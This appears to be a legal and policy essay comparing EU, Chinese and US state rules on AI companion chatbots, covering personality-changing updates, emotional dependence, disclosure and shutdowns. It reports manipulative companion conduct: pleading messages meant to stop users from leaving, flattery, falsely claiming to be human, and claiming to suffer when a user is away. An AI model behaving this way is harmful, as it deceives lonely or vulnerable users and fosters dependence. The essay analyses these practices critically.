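Article 19 of Directive 2019/770 is the closest thing to a general rule on updates. It applies when a company changes a digital service beyond what is necessary to keep it working as the contract and the law require. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, and the company must explain the change clearly and not charge the consumer extra for it.

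If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, she can cancel free of charge. The company must tell her reasonably in advance what will change and when, in a form she can keep, such as an email. She then has 30 days to cancel from the notice or the change, whichever is later. She can't cancel on this ground if the company lets her keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

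Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin and pays monthly for Brandt, and the company moves him to a model that gives sensible advice and hardly ever teases her. The directive's preamble calls for judging objectively whether such a change is more than minor, taking into account the nature and purpose of the service and the main features that are normal for services of its type. The answer therefore doesn't depend on how upset Ruth is. A company that advertises characters with a personality of their own could hardly argue that personality isn't a main feature. Ruth would have a good case, especially if many users reported the same change.

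She would have a weaker case if Brandt were a persona she had set up in ChatGPT. A court might decide that a general-purpose assistant is mainly meant to give useful answers, which the new model does better. She could reply that OpenAI listed warmth among the reasons subscribers wanted GPT-4o back, but the company could point to its settings for adjusting warmth. The result might depend on how well those settings worked.

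Other changes are easier to judge. Replika's removal of erotic role play, a paid feature, would be hard to call minor, while a slightly different greeting would be minor even if one user hated it. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on imagined updates could help a court decide the cases in between, but the court would also want evidence about the actual update.

Cancelling is a poor remedy for someone who wants her companion back. Ruth would recover money she had paid for the coming months and could ask for copies of things she had created, but Brandt would still be different. It is unclear how a court would calculate the unused part of a lifetime subscription. The exception for keeping the old version gives companies a better incentive, because a company that offers the old version needn't fear cancellations, but it has to offer that version for free. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o in August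 2025 for subscribers only, which wouldn't have met this condition for someone on the free plan who had to start paying.

If an update goes wrong, the directive generally lets a consumer require the company to fix the faulty service free of charge and within a reasonable time, unless this would be impossible or disproportionately expensive. Someone in Andrea's position who lived in the EU could have asked Replika to restore Xander's memory and gender instead of fighting for refunds. Replika could have done this only if the old data still existed, so a company that wants to be able to repair its mistakes should make a backup before each update.

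The Chinese Measures regulate updates only as a safety matter. Article 10 requires providers to set safety requirements for upgrades, and Article 22 requires a new safety assessment when new technology changes a service significantly. Neither article requires providers to tell users what has changed, so a company could send its assessment to the regulator without telling users that their companion's personality is different.

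### Dependence

China has the broadest rules on dependence. Article 8 bars providers from catering to users so excessively that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence. These rules protect adults as well as children, and Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18.

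China's rules also require the service to remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. The full text applies this to everyone and requires a separate, prominent warning for people who show signs of dependence, though the summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) makes the reminder sound limited to that group. Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it from obstructing the user by continuing the conversation. Most of the tactics in De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit would probably break this rule.

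The hard part is deciding when a companion makes its users dependent. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* notes that the required safety assessment has no separate category for dependence, so regulators may have to infer it from figures such as how long people use the service. A heavy user who wasn't dependent would then appear more dependent than someone who had stopped seeing her friends but chatted for only forty minutes a day.

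Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the Measures identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider a user's mental condition. That could protect a lonely 35-year-old, who is neither a minor nor elderly, but the provider would have to collect more sensitive information about her. Dong and Wang also want separate duties for companies that provide a companion directly and those that provide one indirectly. A similar question about each firm's duties arises when one runs the app and another changes the model behind it.

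California lawmakers dropped a broader rule on dependence from SB 243 before enacting it. An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), omits this duty and concentrates on suicide prevention and minors.

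Laws taking effect in Oregon and Washington on 1 January 2027 restrict reward loops and messages simulating abandonment, but Just Security notes that these restrictions protect only minors. From that date, it could be unlawful for a companion to tell a 17-year-old in Portland "Please don't leave, I need you!", but sending the same message to an adult there might not break any dedicated companion law.

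New York's new law, S9051B, goes furthest to protect children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) lists simulated emotions, flattery and some uses of what a child has previously told the chatbot among them. The bill's sponsor was concerned about chatbots that act sad when young users lose interest in them.

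The EU has no rule specifically on emotional dependence. Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative techniques that distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover a companion that pressures a suicidal user to stay in a conversation, but it would be much harder to apply to one that gets an ordinary user to stay a little longer.

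OpenAI has adopted its own rules on dependence. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to the standard safety testing for new models, and under its published guidance, models should support users' ties to other people. The company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, which is 1.5 million people for every billion users. In OpenAI's automated tests, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version.

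These tests show that a company can measure and change some of what its model says to an attached user. They can't show whether users became less dependent, because OpenAI scored only the model's replies. OpenAI also wrote the standard it used. An outside researcher could learn more by following the same users before and after such a change, and recording their contact with other people and whether they missed the way the model used to talk.

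*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares a draft of the Chinese rules with the New York and California laws and finds different assumptions behind them. The American laws mostly let adults decide how close they want to be to a machine, but the laws intervene in emergencies. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their existing relationships. This resembles the difference between respecting a relationship that adults choose and discouraging attachment, and evidence about loneliness alone can't show which approach is right.

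### Telling users what the companion is

China, New York and California all require notice that a companion is AI, but they differ on when. Article 18 of the Chinese Measures requires providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, not a person. New York requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the interaction continues (Counsel Stack's *New York § 1702*). California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the companion was human. For users the operator knows are minors, it also requires a reminder at least every three hours.

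Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design their systems so that people are told, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are interacting with AI. This doesn't apply when it would be obvious to someone reasonably well informed and observant. A company could argue that it is obvious to anyone who downloads an app called an AI companion.

None of these notice rules clearly settles what Brandt must say when Ruth sincerely asks whether he is human. In New York, he might give her a false answer hours after she sees a notice. In California, the false answer might mislead a reasonable person and so trigger the duty to notify her, but a court might decide that a reasonable person wouldn't believe a character in a companion app. General laws against deceiving consumers might also apply. A direct duty to answer truthfully, like the one Gausen and colleagues propose, would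 be much simpler to understand.

The definitions leave out some companions. New York's law covers a system only if it remembers earlier interactions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). It may not cover a companion that never asks such questions, no matter how attached its users are. The law also excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could try to use that exclusion for ChatGPT, even though Yurina Noguchi married a persona that runs on it.

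S9051B closes much of this gap for young people. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a customer-service or research chatbot is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. The law would therefore cover an assistant that helps with spreadsheets but will also talk about a breakup.

Authorities have so far relied mostly on older, broader laws. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's owner €5 million in April 2025 for breaches of privacy law, including inadequate age checks. In October 2026, eight American states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot hurt children and deceived adults, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The Federal Trade Commission began questioning seven companies about companion chatbots in September 2025, but Just Security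 found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

### When protecting users ends their relationships

China's ban on inducing dependence doesn't require companies to close existing companions for adults. A provider could in principle keep one running if it didn't cater to users excessively or damage their other relationships. But Doubao, Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao have all removed user-made personas, Yuanbao on 30 June.

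The fines are unlikely to explain this caution. The maximum is about $30,000, a small sum for a service like Doubao, which had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026. An order to stop the service would cost the company much more, and app stores must also act against services that break the rules, sometimes by removing them. When a rule is vague and the worst penalty is closure, a company has good reason to drop a feature that makes it little money.

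The Measures could have reduced the harm with a transitional rule for people who were already attached. They gave companies three months between publication and 15 July, but didn't require them to use that time to prepare users. Article 10 already makes providers responsible for safety when a service ends, so regulators might be able to require a gradual ending, a usable export and information about support without rewriting the Measures. Minors can't legally keep a virtual partner, so even a short supervised goodbye would need a clear exception, because the company offering it would otherwise be providing the relationship the law bans.

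A similar conflict may soon arise in New York. S9051B also applies to users whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who refuses to show identification could find on 1 January that her companion no longer expresses affection or refers to things she told it last week. She could get the old behaviour back by proving her age, if the company offers a check, but she might have chosen a chatbot because she could talk to it anonymously. Companies should explain this before the change, or she may think her companion has turned cold towards her.

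Rules on ending a conversation can also conflict with rules on handling a crisis. Suppose a user in Shanghai tells her companion that she wants to die and then asks to end the conversation. Article 19 requires the service to stop, while Article 13 requires the provider to intervene and promptly contact her guardian or emergency contact. The provider can do both by ending the chat, showing her where to get help and having someone phone her guardian or emergency contact. It shouldn't have the companion beg her to stay, even for a good reason, because she may be unable to tell that plea from one meant to keep her subscribed.

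When a companion service is sold, protecting users' privacy can conflict with letting them keep their companions. If Character.AI had to get every user's consent before transferring their chats to a buyer, someone who had used it for two years but missed the email could lose her companion. Transferring all chats automatically would avoid this, but it would give two years of her most private conversations to a company she has never heard of. China's Article 16 generally requires explicit consent before a provider gives such data to a third party. The seller could address both concerns by storing unclaimed chats securely for some months and transferring each user's records only when she next logs in and agrees.

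### Duties that no rule yet covers

None of these rules gives an adult a right to know which model is answering her. Article 19 may require notice when a company changes the whole service, but it is much less clear whether it applies when a platform switches models for a single emotional message. A small label on the reply would tell her, and the company could let users turn it off if they find it distracting.

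No rule requires a company to test a companion's memory before telling users that it remembers them, although a false claim could break general consumer law. The companion laws also don't address a companion that tells an adult user it suffers when she is away. The Chinese ban on psychological manipulation might apply if the company used that claim to push her into a bad decision, but it wouldn't require the companion to admit uncertainty when she sincerely asked what it felt.

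The largest gap is funding for a shutdown. A company in trouble that has promised sixty days' notice may run out of cash before it can pay for sixty more days of servers. European law already requires firms that sell package holidays to protect customers' payments in case of bankruptcy. A similar rule could require companion companies to set aside enough money to run the service through a notice period and export everyone's records. It would raise prices somewhat and might keep out a few small developers, but users would no longer depend on a failing company to find the money to shut down decently.
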